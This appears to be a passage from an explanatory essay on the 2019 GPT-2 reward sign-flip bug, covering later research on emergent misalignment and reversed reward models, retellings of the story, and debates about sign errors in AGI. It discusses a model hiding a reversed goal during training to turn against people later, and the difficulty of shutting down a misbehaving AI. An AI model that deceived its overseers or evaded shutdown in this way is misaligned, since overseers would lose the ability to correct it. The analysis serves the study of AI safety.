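In all these cases, the altered reward directly favored the behavior that resulted. Since 2025, researchers have also studied models that behave badly in areas their training never covered, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues were the first to report that language models trained on examples of insecure code went on to behave badly well beyond programming. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then found the same effect in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. This is the closest equivalent to the 2019 reward, since both favored outputs that a correct reward would have discouraged. They also identified internal features associated with "misaligned personas" and showed that these features helped cause the behavior.

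Others have since found that training data need not look harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming a reward, excluding any that contained harmful behavior, and still observed it. Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) produced it in open models through reinforcement learning, but the reward had little effect until after a short warm-up. In 2019, GPT-2 would have needed no warm-up if it already sometimes wrote explicit passages.

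The newest follow-up examines the reward model instead of the model trained with it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash further trained two strong public reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for advice. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, matched for length, and the label always marked the harmful response as better. All 1,000 pairs came from a single field, either medicine or finance.

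Swapping the labels in this way is mathematically a sign flip. Write r(s) for the score of the sound response, r(h) for the score of the harmful one, and σ for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With correct labels, the loss for a pair is −log σ(r(s) − r(h)). With swapped labels, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(h)-r(s)\big) \;=\; -\log\sigma\big([-r(s)]-[-r(h)]\big)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss with −r in place of r. Training on swapped labels therefore has the same effect as negating the score inside the loss, which is one place the 2019 error could have been.

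The Llama-based reward model had learned from 26 million curated pairs, and before the extra training on 1,000 reversed pairs, it preferred the harmful response in none of 799 new test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful response in 86% of test pairs from the seven other fields, which included law, sport and home safety. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97%. The effect was weakest for the medically trained model on relationship advice, at 55%.

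Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language model on the same data, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the harmful responses, as text to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used both responses, training the language model to favor the one marked as better without a separate reward model. The results for the Llama-based models and the medical data were:

| Model and training | Preferred the harmful response before | Preferred it after |
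|---|---|---|
| Reward model, reversed labels | 0% | 87.6% |
| Language model, DPO on the reversed pairs | 24.8% | 66.8% |
| Language model, supervised on the harmful responses | 24.8% | 54.2% |
| Reward model, sound advice with the politer response marked as better | 0% | 9.5% |

The percentages for language models here are based on which of two prewritten responses a model assigns a higher probability, adjusted for length. This is a weaker test than having the model write its own response. The DPO-trained models gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' study, while the models trained by supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers between 1.2% and 8% of the time. A model that prefers bad text does not always produce it, but the 2019 model did because reinforcement learning adjusts what a policy writes.

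The politeness test in the last row helps explain how so few examples could have such a large effect. A reward model computes a score by comparing its internal state at the last token with a fixed direction. Puri and Prakash found that any narrow training, harmful or harmless, reduced the angle between the states for sound and harmful advice from about 28 degrees to about 4. A slight rotation was then enough to give harmful advice the higher score, and only the reversed labels caused that rotation. The average gap in scores also shrank, from 37 points in favor of sound advice to about 3 points in favor of harmful advice. A program that rescales scores before training a policy, as the 2019 one did, would magnify such a small gap again.

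Ordinary checks might not reveal the damage. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the medically trained model scored 78.5%, down from 83.8% but still above the other, unmodified reward model's 77.9%. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3%. A reward model trained entirely on reversed labels would have been easier to detect, because on new comparisons it would have picked the labelers' choice less often than chance. The 2019 team retrained its online reward model from the starting point each time, so a sign error in the loss would have caused this more obvious failure.

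The effect was uneven in these experiments. On pairs built from Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the financially trained reward model preferred the harmful response 90% of the time for a question about a husband but 3% of the time for one about historical figures. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found early signs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful training can predict which questions it will later answer badly. If that holds up, the starting model helps determine where the harmful behavior appears, much as the reference model determined which kinds of bad text the 2019 policy could easily produce.

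The main difference is that the faulty GPT-2 of 2019 wrote explicit text on the task it was being trained on, while a model with emergent misalignment also misbehaves on tasks the reward did not cover. The 2019 account describes no misbehavior on other tasks, so the incident is a case of a model learning exactly what its reward favored.

The faulty model may still have changed in other ways. The KL penalty applied only to continuations of novel excerpts, so it did not directly limit how the policy would continue a news story or a recipe. The model's size would not have ruled out a broader effect either, since Turner and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in models with 500 million parameters, fewer than the 774 million of the main 2019 model. But GPT-2 had been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant whose advice or stated values could turn bad, so a researcher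 would have had to look for the effect in some other way. The 2019 paper reported no test on other kinds of text.

### A rerun that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments combines a reversed score with human labels and a rule against one kind of text. Anyone could now build that combination from OpenAI's published code and labels, which Hugging Face's 2023 reproduction got working with the correct sign. This would only require multiplying the reward model's scores by −1 before they reach the policy, leaving the reward model's training and the KL penalty unchanged.

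If the policy then wrote only explicit text, the published offline labels would be enough to explain the incident. If it wrote about quarrels and funerals instead, the 2019 run probably differed in some important way, perhaps by using online labels. A failure at 124 million parameters, the size used in the reproduction, would be less informative because the faulty run probably used the larger model.

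A second version could test the labelers' rule. The researcher would remove every comparison that contained an explicit continuation, train a new reward model on the rest and reverse its sign as before. If the policy then produced gloomy but not obscene text, the rejected explicit examples would be the cause of any obscenity in the first version. Running both versions at KL targets of 6 and 10 nats would show how rare explicit text was in the reference model, since the higher target lets the policy produce much rarer text.

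A further test could have the finished model continue news articles and Reddit posts, which neither version would have used in training. If it wrote explicit text there, that would mean the reversed reward had changed GPT-2 beyond the task it was trained on.

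## How the story has been retold since 2019

People outside OpenAI started retelling the GPT-2 incident in the month the company disclosed it, and nearly all of them worked from the same paragraph. Over the next few years, retellings omitted some of its sentences and added details that nobody at OpenAI has confirmed.

### The first readers

In September 2019, a commenter on a forum about the risks of advanced AI quoted the paragraph and wrote that it made one scenario harder to dismiss. In that scenario, a bug puts a minus sign in front of an AI system's utility function, the formula it uses to rank possible outcomes, so the system pursues whatever its designers most wanted to avoid. Forum members already knew the idea as a hypothetical, and the GPT-2 bug was a small real case of it. Someone in the same exchange suggested that the article under discussion link to the incident.

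Programmers on a technology news forum also discussed OpenAI's announcement, but much of their talk was about other things, including how to fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model at home and whether anyone would sell human preference labels to hobbyists. A participant who identified himself as Scale AI's founder wrote that the company was excited about the research.

One commenter there did pick out the bug, as an example of how easily an AI can "go evil" when nobody worries about safety. The commenter said the run continued because the only people authorized to stop it were asleep. That is a fair inference, since the authors later suggested that labelers should have had a way to halt training. But the team did worry about safety, and had moved from games to language for that reason.

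### What the quotations left out

The paper's disclosure of the bug has seven sentences. A 2019 commenter who worried about a negated utility function quoted the first six and omitted the last, which proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord. The 2020 question *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes only the first five, so it also omits the authors' admission that they were asleep during training.

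Both people quoted OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, so neither quotation includes the phrase that appears only in the paper, about the model producing explicit text no matter how innocuous its starting point.

The shorter quotation probably explains the mistaken claim in the 2020 thread that OpenAI had turned the system off. One participant, arguing about how likely a repeat was, said the incident had already happened "for an important AI system", but the model was a research version of GPT-2 used to continue passages from novels.

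In a later discussion, someone who seems to be the person who asked the 2020 question mentioned that the researchers had been asleep and took this as a sign of carelessness. Another participant saw nothing wrong with it, given how little risk the model posed.

### The animated video

Most people who know the story probably know it from an animated video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Jai wrote the script, Writer substantially reworked it, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, narrated it. Writer posted the text of *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January 2024. The text also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and a podcast that turns forum posts into synthetic speech released an audio version.

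The longest of the script's four parts explains RLHF with a cast of coaches. The policy is the Apprentice. The reward model is the Values Coach, which learns to predict what the human raters would approve of. The frozen reference model is the Coherence Coach, a grumpy traditionalist who cares only about realistic text. The Values Coach and the Coherence Coach together make up the Megacoach. The bug makes the Coherence Coach reward nonsense, but it also reverses the Megacoach, which corrects the Coherence Coach and turns the Values Coach into a "Dark Coach of Pure Evil".

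This is the most careful part of the video. It explains the double reversal worked out earlier, −(r + β·KL), without algebra, so viewers learn why the text stayed fluent, which they would not learn from being told only that "the sign was wrong".

The coaches simplify the training. The Coherence Coach represents only half of the KL penalty because it ignores variety. The script also has the Dark Coach repeatedly demand a "hornier" draft, whereas PPO can only reinforce explicit passages that the policy happens to write.

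A more serious omission is the BookCorpus novels. In the script, the Apprentice starts as an exact copy of GPT-2, and GPT-2's training on web pages explains why it writes sexual content. Viewers don't learn that the model already specialized in fiction before the bug.

Jai and Writer acknowledged in the script that OpenAI had never revealed the exact details, and they marked the deleted minus sign as a guess. Writer's introduction to the script and the description published with *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* both omit this caveat and attribute the behavior to "flipping a single minus sign". Anyone who reads the description but skips the video sees a guess presented as fact and learns of only one flipped sign, although OpenAI reported two.

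The Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of the post was more accurate. It mentions a coding error, an attempt to align GPT-2's writing with human preferences, and a model that wrote only explicit text, all of which are in the disclosure.

### Disclosed, inferred and added

The table compares details from the forum threads and the video with what Ziegler and colleagues published. Details marked "Inferred" go beyond the disclosure but have some support in it, while those marked "Added" have none.

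| Detail in a retelling | Closest published statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 wrote only explicit text, and fluently | The same | Disclosed |
| One bug reversed two signs | The same, without the code | Disclosed |
| The researchers woke the next morning to find the result | They were asleep during training and noticed the problem after it finished | Disclosed, except for the morning |
| Someone deleted a minus sign | A refactor reversed the signs | Inferred |
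| Labelers rejected explicit text in vain while the model trained | A labeler with something like an Andon cord could have stopped the run | Inferred |
| Each rejection taught the model to write something more explicit | None | Inferred, and possible only with online labels |
| The only people who could stop the run were asleep | The authors were asleep, and labelers had no cord to pull | Inferred |
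| One researcher made a typo | "One of our code refactors" | Added |
| The researcher made the change at night, before going home | None | Added |
| OpenAI wanted GPT-2 to be as helpful and ethical as possible | Labelers picked the happiest continuation of a story and rejected offensive ones | Added |
| The labelers were a failsafe | The labelers supplied training data | Added |
| The explicit text scandalized or annoyed the labelers | None | Added |
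| OpenAI turned the system off during training | Training had finished before anyone noticed | Contradicted |

Some of these additions are harmless. A tired programmer heading home makes a better story than a refactor. Still, the detail blames one person's slip, while "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" refers to "our" code. A refactor is also a larger job than a typo and may have moved or rewritten many lines. A reviewer who checked them one at a time might have found nothing odd in any of them.

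In the scene with the labelers, Jai and Writer describe a feedback loop in which harsher judgments produced more explicit text. This is the most interesting inference because it could well be true, but only if the run was online, which OpenAI's researchers never confirmed.

The script is also right that the labelers would have seen only a fraction of the responses, at most 1% if the faulty run matched the main sentiment experiment.

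By calling the labelers a failsafe, Jai and Writer present OpenAI as a company that paid for humans in the loop for safety and then saw the precaution fail. But the labelers only supplied training data and could not stop the run. The script leaves out the Andon cord, as the forum quotations had, so the best-known version of the story omits the only remedy the paper proposed.

In the video, a company tries to make GPT-2 helpful and ethical but gets an obscene model. This neat reversal hides what was odd about the result. The real aim was cheerful fiction, and the opposite of that would have been miserable fiction. The obscenity came from a rule that most people would have considered a minor part of the task. A helpful and ethical model sounds more like the goal of later chatbots than of a program that continued stories for 24 tokens at a time. The embellishment has some basis, since the project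 did have a safety motive, but that motive was to test a training method rather than to make GPT-2 ethical.

Jai and Writer also classify the incident as "outer misalignment", meaning that developers fail to specify what they want correctly. Whether the label fits depends on what counts as specifying. In *AI Safety 101*, a textbook-style introduction to the subject, the question is whether the loss function matches the designers' intention, and the reversed reward plainly did not. But its standard cases are different. In one, a Soviet nail factory maximized exactly the measure its planners had chosen, making tiny useless nails when paid by number and then huge useless ones when paid by weight.

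The 2019 researchers specified the right reward, but a bug in their code reversed its sign. *AI Safety 101* mentions buggy implementations separately, as a way for things to go wrong even when the reward is well specified. That description fits the incident better. The script partly reflects this distinction when it warns that other kinds of misalignment will be much harder to avoid than a typo.

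### Courses and a sibling story

The video has since become teaching material. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists it first among the resources in at least three course units. In *Unit 3*, on reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, it comes before an illustrated explanation of RLHF, a paper on training models with written principles, and a survey of RLHF's open problems. In "Training safer models", it is first on a 35-minute reading list, and in "What makes aligning AI difficult?", it comes before an explanation of how Anthropic trains Claude.

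The video's placement makes sense because it explains a reward model and a KL penalty in a few minutes and shows newcomers why both matter. But the 2019 paper is not among the required resources in the units on RLHF and on training safer models, so many students will have learned about the typo, the drive home and the failsafe without reading the seven sentences in the paper that the story is based on.

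Another OpenAI anecdote now in circulation is easy to confuse with this one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) tells how Paul Christiano's team at the company accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model steered every text toward a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

The wedding story and the 2019 bug both involve OpenAI, the same researcher and a reward for cheerfulness, and in both the model ends up writing about a single subject. In the wedding story the reward had the correct sign, so the model learned to write the kind of text that the reward model scored highest. The 2019 bug flipped the sign, so GPT-2 learned to write the kind that scored lowest. Both results come from the same process under the formula for the optimal policy, with r/β in the exponent for weddings and −r/β for explicit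 text. Someone who half remembers the two stories could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI's model wrote erotica because it had been trained too hard to be happy.

### How audiences took it

The video's title drew viewers, and many of them wanted to talk about the word "lewd" in it. On Lemmy, a network of discussion boards similar to Reddit, mozz posted the video and praised how it communicated the importance of AI safety. The replies soon turned to tips on which chatbots would write erotica and what hardware they needed. One viewer said that only businesses and parents worry about an AI being too lewd, and that for everyone else it was probably a plus.

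mozz answered that nobody would suffer much if ChatGPT talked about sex. The point was that developers can easily release a capable system but find it hard to release one that they are sure will do exactly what they want. This is a good summary of the incident, and the video's poster had to supply it in the comments.

Another viewer on the same board complained about clickbait, but softened on learning that Miles was involved. mozz guessed that the video used a story with sex in it, cute animation and a provocative title because years of clear explanations had reached a limited audience. mozz had also mistakenly introduced Rational Animations as Miles's channel, when Miles was the narrator.

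People who already cared about AI safety were split on the video. One reader of the script thought the comments had turned too quickly to arguing about whether lewd text is bad, but still valued the video for showing that misalignment can happen in real life, not just in theory. Another called it a major failure of messaging because people would miss the intended lesson. Someone who had followed the comments on the channel's earlier videos found these acceptable by comparison.

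A more skeptical reader wrote that the actual harm was some annoyed content moderators, and compared this with a mining accident that kills people. The annoyance is an embellishment, since "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not describe how the labelers felt. But the objection is reasonable, because the "maximally bad output" in the joke is explicit text, which a large part of the audience does not think is bad.

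### Why this story and not another

The same paper describes a failure that is arguably more typical of human feedback, in which the summarizing model learned to copy. Writer and Jai left it out, probably because it is harder to explain. A storyteller would have to say what a good summary is, how the labelers judged one, and why copying is a problem when the copied sentences are accurate. With the sign flip, the researchers asked for happy stories and got pornography, and a listener can tell at once that something went wrong.

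The story is also easier to retell because the researchers responsible documented the bug themselves. People tend to ask whether strange stories about AI really happened, and anyone retelling this one can answer by citing a section number, as Jai and Writer do near the end of the script. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also set the tone for retellings. It describes the bug, the obscene output and the sleeping researchers in a few plain sentences, with a punch line in "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

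Finally, the paragraph is short enough to paste whole into a comment, and it leaves gaps that people retelling the story can fill. Careful writers mark these gaps, as Jai and Writer did with the minus sign, but they also filled one by adding a programmer who goes home that night.

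## What the bug does and does not show about AI risk

Most people who retell the story are making a point about systems far more capable than GPT-2. The simplest version of that point is that a single error can make a system produce exactly what it has learned people reject. Some go further and argue that the better a system has learned people's judgments, the worse its output will be if an error reverses them.

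### What a reversed reward can find

In the 2019 run, the labels meant to steer GPT-2 away from obscenity were enough to make the model write it once the bug flipped the sign of the reward, without anyone having to collect obscene examples.

The stronger claim holds in a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the reward model's scores and people's real judgments of the reference model's text together follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation c between them. The best policy at a distance of K nats from the reference model then shifts the average judgment by

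$$\Delta q = \pm\, c\,\sqrt{2K}$$

The shift in people's judgment is positive for the intended reward and negative for the reversed one. At 10 nats, it is 2.2 standard deviations with a mediocre reward model (c = 0.5) and 4.0 with a good one (c = 0.9). A more accurate reward model therefore improves the intended result and worsens the reversed one by the same amount.

One faulty run can't confirm a trend, and the 2019 reward model was probably not very accurate. Ziegler and colleagues labeled a sample of sentiment comparisons themselves, and an author and a labeler picked the same continuation only 44% of the time. The reversed policy still settled on explicit text, probably because explicitness is easier to recognize than happiness. A crude reward model may be enough to steer a policy when the instructions single out something conspicuous.

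In the 2020 LessWrong thread about the bug, one participant objected that a reversed goal gives the worst possible outcome only if the original goal described human values correctly. If the description were flawed, the participant argued, the system would just use people as fuel and building material. The worst outcome would require a system that was nearly perfect except for one sign. The participant added that GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad.

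The 2019 bug fits this objection fairly well. The reward model had learned to judge the mood of short passages and to apply a rule against offensive content. Reversing it produced sexually explicit text, which was the worst by those standards, though most people could name many worse things.

The same participant was less convincing about a future model that writes programs. They argued that reversing its reward would produce garbage code and leave the model mostly harmless. That is likely if nothing keeps the model's output close to ordinary code. With a working KL penalty, the model would write normal-looking programs that fail their tests, and someone might run them.

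The effect of a sign error also depends on where it occurs. In August 2020, a participant in LessWrong's general *Open & Welcome Thread* compared the problem to a forum that sorts comments by score. Reversing the sort order would put the worst-rated comments first. Making each upvote lower a comment's score would put comments without votes first, which is strange but isn't the opposite of what the designers wanted. Similarly, two of the three ways to get the signs wrong in the 2019 reward lead to gibberish.

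### The 2020 debate about far more capable systems

Anirandis, who started the LessWrong thread about the bug, asked whether a similar error in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause a "hyperexistential catastrophe", meaning an outcome worse than human extinction, such as endless torture. An AGI is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

The chance of such a disaster is the product of three probabilities:

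$$P(\text{flip}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it in time}\mid\text{flip}) \times P(\text{worse than extinction}\mid\text{both})$$

The 2019 bug is strong evidence about the first probability. One participant argued that a flip had already happened at a major AI company and that greater care in future would lower the chance of another only by a factor of ten or so. This participant first estimated the chance of the catastrophe at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 in response to the replies.

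The main opposing argument almost certainly came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Anirandis later named as having answered questions there. He put the chance that a system trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed the reversal at under one in a million. He didn't go lower because he was wary of extremely small probabilities in general. He expected sign flips to happen again, but without a large effect on the world.

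These two numbers measure different things, because Shah's assumes that a flip has happened. Including the probability of a flip could only lower his figure, and the other participant's is still more than 30 times as high. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether people would notice a flip in time, and the fact that one occurred in 2019 cannot settle that.

#### Whether a reversed system would learn anything

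Shah's first reason for confidence was that, in his experience, systems trained on a reversed objective usually fail to learn at all. The 2019 run is an exception, but GPT-2 was not the kind of system he had in mind. It could already write fluent fiction before it was trained on the reversed reward, so it only had to learn which fiction to write.

Leading models now resemble GPT-2 more than Shah's example in this respect, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text before applying any reward. Shah also considered a system that already knows a great deal about the world and then receives a goal as code, which it interprets literally. He thought a sign error was possible there but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. Current models fall between his two cases because they start with broad knowledge, but a reward changes their behavior gradually, through many small updates,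 which gives people time to check for errors.

#### Whether anyone would notice

Participants in *Open & Welcome Thread* disagreed about how much time people would have. Anirandis expected the developers of something as important as AGI to be extremely careful and to test for sign errors. Another participant replied that many organizations have careful developers and automated tests, but that each safeguard sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they all fail at once. This commenter cited a then-recent warehouse explosion that began with welders trying to make the building safer.

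Participants also worried about speed. One recalled that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, had trained in about two hours, and imagined someone with a larger computing cluster changing the code just before a bathroom break. Another expected the serious risks to begin during training, when a system learns fastest and has the most computing power. This person called the sleeping researchers a clear case of nobody watching at the crucial time, but considered it weak evidence about what OpenAI would do later. Someone replied that computing is too expensive for companies to stop training every night.

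Later events partly support both sides. OpenAI now pages staff about serious alarms, much as Anirandis expected, and in 2026 Anthropic caught a fairly subtle training problem within days. But an error at Anthropic that exposed private reasoning to the reward code affected three models. A sign flip should be easier to catch, since its effects show in the samples.

Anirandis came to a similar view and began to worry more about errors introduced after deployment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had given an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating all the programs that use it. A system that keeps learning from live data would then start working against its target. Tests before release would not catch this, because the system was correct at the time.

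A capable system might also hide the error. Anirandis asked Shah whether an AGI with a reversed goal could behave well in training and turn against people later. Shah thought this unlikely, because a system needs time to learn how to deceive. He expected it only if developers built the abilities first and added the goal afterwards. Laboratories now train models in a way closer to this, so this part of his answer is weaker than it was in 2020.

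A flip like the 2019 one is likely to show in a model's output because hiding it would lower the model's reward. The reversed reward is higher for text that labelers reject, so if a policy wrote acceptable text to avoid suspicion, training would push it back toward unacceptable text. Hiding the flip would make sense only for a model that already had a goal of its own and was willing to give up reward to protect it. Nothing in the 2019 account suggests that GPT-2 had such a goal.

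#### Whether people could switch it off

Shah also argued that developers would simply turn a faulty system off. That would have been easy with the 2019 research model, which had no users. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes how much harder it could be to shut down a product. If an OpenAI engineer had discovered GPT-4 secretly preparing to copy itself across the Internet, the company would have had to shut down ChatGPT and several services for programmers, running in multiple data centers. People also put off decisions with serious downsides. In one of the article's examples, managers facing a schedule delay kept persuading themselves that a storm would miss their rocket, until it was too late to move it indoors.

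In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Shah gave a more general reason for optimism. If AI improves gradually, systems will probably fail in less serious ways before any failure causes extinction, and people will learn from the earlier failures. The GPT-2 bug is a good example of an early failure that did little harm. It is less clear that the field learned from it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* proposed an Andon cord, a way for any labeler to stop training when something looks wrong, but no laboratory is known to have adopted one.

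#### What to do about a tiny probability

The participants also disagreed about what to do if the chance is tiny. The one who had estimated 1 in 30,000 thought that even one in a million was too high for an outcome this bad, especially because preventing sign errors seemed to take little effort. Shah replied that people shouldn't act on an estimate of one in a million if they chose it only because they felt uneasy giving a smaller number. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens an absurdly large harm if refused. The other participant answered that their own estimate had a concrete basis in the bug that had already occurred.

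Shah also argued that warning machine learning researchers about sign flips that lead to eternal torture would mainly convince them that people worried about AI risk are crazy. He thought this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk really were 1 in 30,000. Researchers can still check for sign errors because they waste computing time, without any mention of catastrophe.

### Wrong goal or wrong code

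The animated video labels the bug outer misalignment, meaning a wrongly specified goal. The label fits if the specification is the program, since only the program trains the model, but not if the specification is the formula, which was correct.

The faulty GPT-2 did what its reward favored, so on either reading the bug was not a case of inner misalignment, in which a model learns to pursue something else.

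In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah prefers to define alignment failures by what the system does, as cases in which an AI competently does something its designers did not intend. The fluent explicit text meets that definition. If the refactor had left the penalty reversed, the model would have written gibberish, which Shah's definition would probably exclude as incompetence, so two almost identical coding errors would fall into different categories.

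Treating the bug as a badly specified goal suggests that researchers should write clearer instructions, collect more human labels or train a better reward model. None of these would have prevented the 2019 result, and by the formula above, a better reward model could have made it worse. Treating the bug as a coding error suggests that researchers need tests to catch such errors.

A short training run would have been a more reliable check on the refactor than an extra hour spent reading the code, which one participant in the 2020 thread thought would have been enough. Ziegler and colleagues had already run tests that used a small model and an automatic sentiment score, with no labelers. If they had repeated one after the refactor, a falling sentiment score would have revealed a reversed reward, and gibberish would have revealed a reversed penalty. The test could have been short, since Romero's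 later experiment turned GPT-2's film reviews negative with about 25,000 samples. It would have missed an error that affected only the code for human labels, and Ziegler and colleagues did not report whether they ran such a test.

The GPT-2 bug is evidence that an ordinary programming mistake can produce competent behavior that nobody wanted. It provides little evidence about the common worry that nobody can write down human values well enough for a powerful system to pursue them safely, because the researchers had a usable goal and a coding error reversed it.

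### From one reward model to many graders

The direct harm in 2019 was small. OpenAI lost a night of computing and perhaps some labels, and there is no sign that it released the faulty model. If the run collected labels during training and used as many comparisons as the main sentiment experiment, freelancers together read at most about 20,000 explicit snippets, which would have been unpleasant.

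In 2019 a single reward model scored every continuation. Anthropic's models now train in many environments, each with its own scoring, so a similar sign error in one grader would affect only part of the training.

Suppose that a share f of the training episodes has a reversed reward and that the model treats all the tasks alike. The average push toward good behavior is then

$$(1-f)\,r - f\,r = (1-2f)\,r$$

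If 1% of episodes are reversed and the model can't tell which ones, training still pushes in the right direction at 98% of its normal strength, so the error does little damage. But a capable model can usually tell tasks apart by their prompts. If the reversed episodes all came from certain tasks, it could learn the opposite behavior on those and behave well on the rest. The run's average reward would hardly change, so researchers would have to plot the reward for each environment separately to find the problem.

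The damage might also spread to other tasks, as it did in Puri and Prakash's reward models and in the research on emergent misalignment. Splitting the reward among many graders makes a total reversal less likely but a partial one harder to detect.

The danger also depends on what the reversed grader measures. If a grader rewards an agent for finishing a task, reversing it rewards any failure, and the easiest way to fail is to do nothing. Reversing a grader that penalizes damage, such as deleting someone's files, rewards the agent for causing damage. The second error is much more dangerous, especially if the other graders keep their correct signs, so that training still makes the agent more capable. The drug-discovery group made this kind of change on purpose when it reversed only the toxicity term in its software.

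An agent that runs code or sends messages can also do harm during training, before anyone reads its output. GPT-2 could only write 24 tokens at a time, so its explicit text affected nobody until someone read it. A reversed grader could reward an agent for harms other than the security violations that OpenAI's monitors mainly look for.

### Making the opposite of the goal less terrible

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposed designing AGI so that no small error could make it produce outcomes worse than extinction. If a system contains a complete formula for human values, a single flipped sign could make it pursue the opposite of those values. He therefore advised against giving early AGI such a formula, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. A flipped sign could still cause a disaster, but the system would lack the information needed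 to find the worst one.

Yudkowsky also considered a simpler patch, in which developers would add a second term, W, to the system's real values, V, so that its goal became U = V + W. W would make some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, the worst possible thing. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign of U, the system would fill the universe with that paper instead of torturing people. He rejected this version because a system able to redesign itself would have a reason to delete W, the only thing that made the paper matter.

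Anirandis raised a different objection, that an error might reverse V but not W. The system would then pursue the opposite of human values while still avoiding the paper, so the decoy would do nothing. The GPT-2 bug had this pattern, since its net effect was to reverse the score and leave the KL penalty working.

Anirandis also quoted an idea from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. Let U be a goal that ranges from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature that the system can set to either 1 or −1. The system is trained to maximize X·U. If the sign flips, the system does best by setting X to −1 and still making U as large as possible. This protects against an error in the final sign, but not against one inside U, such as an error in the reward model's loss in the 2019 program.

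Yudkowsky's suggestion for systems that learn from human labels is closer to what OpenAI was doing. He proposed that labelers give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse, so that the system never learns to distinguish them. OpenAI's labelers passed over both gloomy and explicit continuations, but the reward model could still learn to rank the two kinds from how often each was passed over.

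Labeling each passage separately as acceptable or unacceptable would have better hidden that labelers ranked explicit passages below gloomy ones. If labelers had marked both kinds unacceptable and the reward model had scored them equally, the faulty model would have written about twenty gloomy passages for every explicit one, given the shares assumed earlier (20% gloomy and 1% explicit). But the correctly working model would then have had no more reason to avoid explicit scenes than sad ones.
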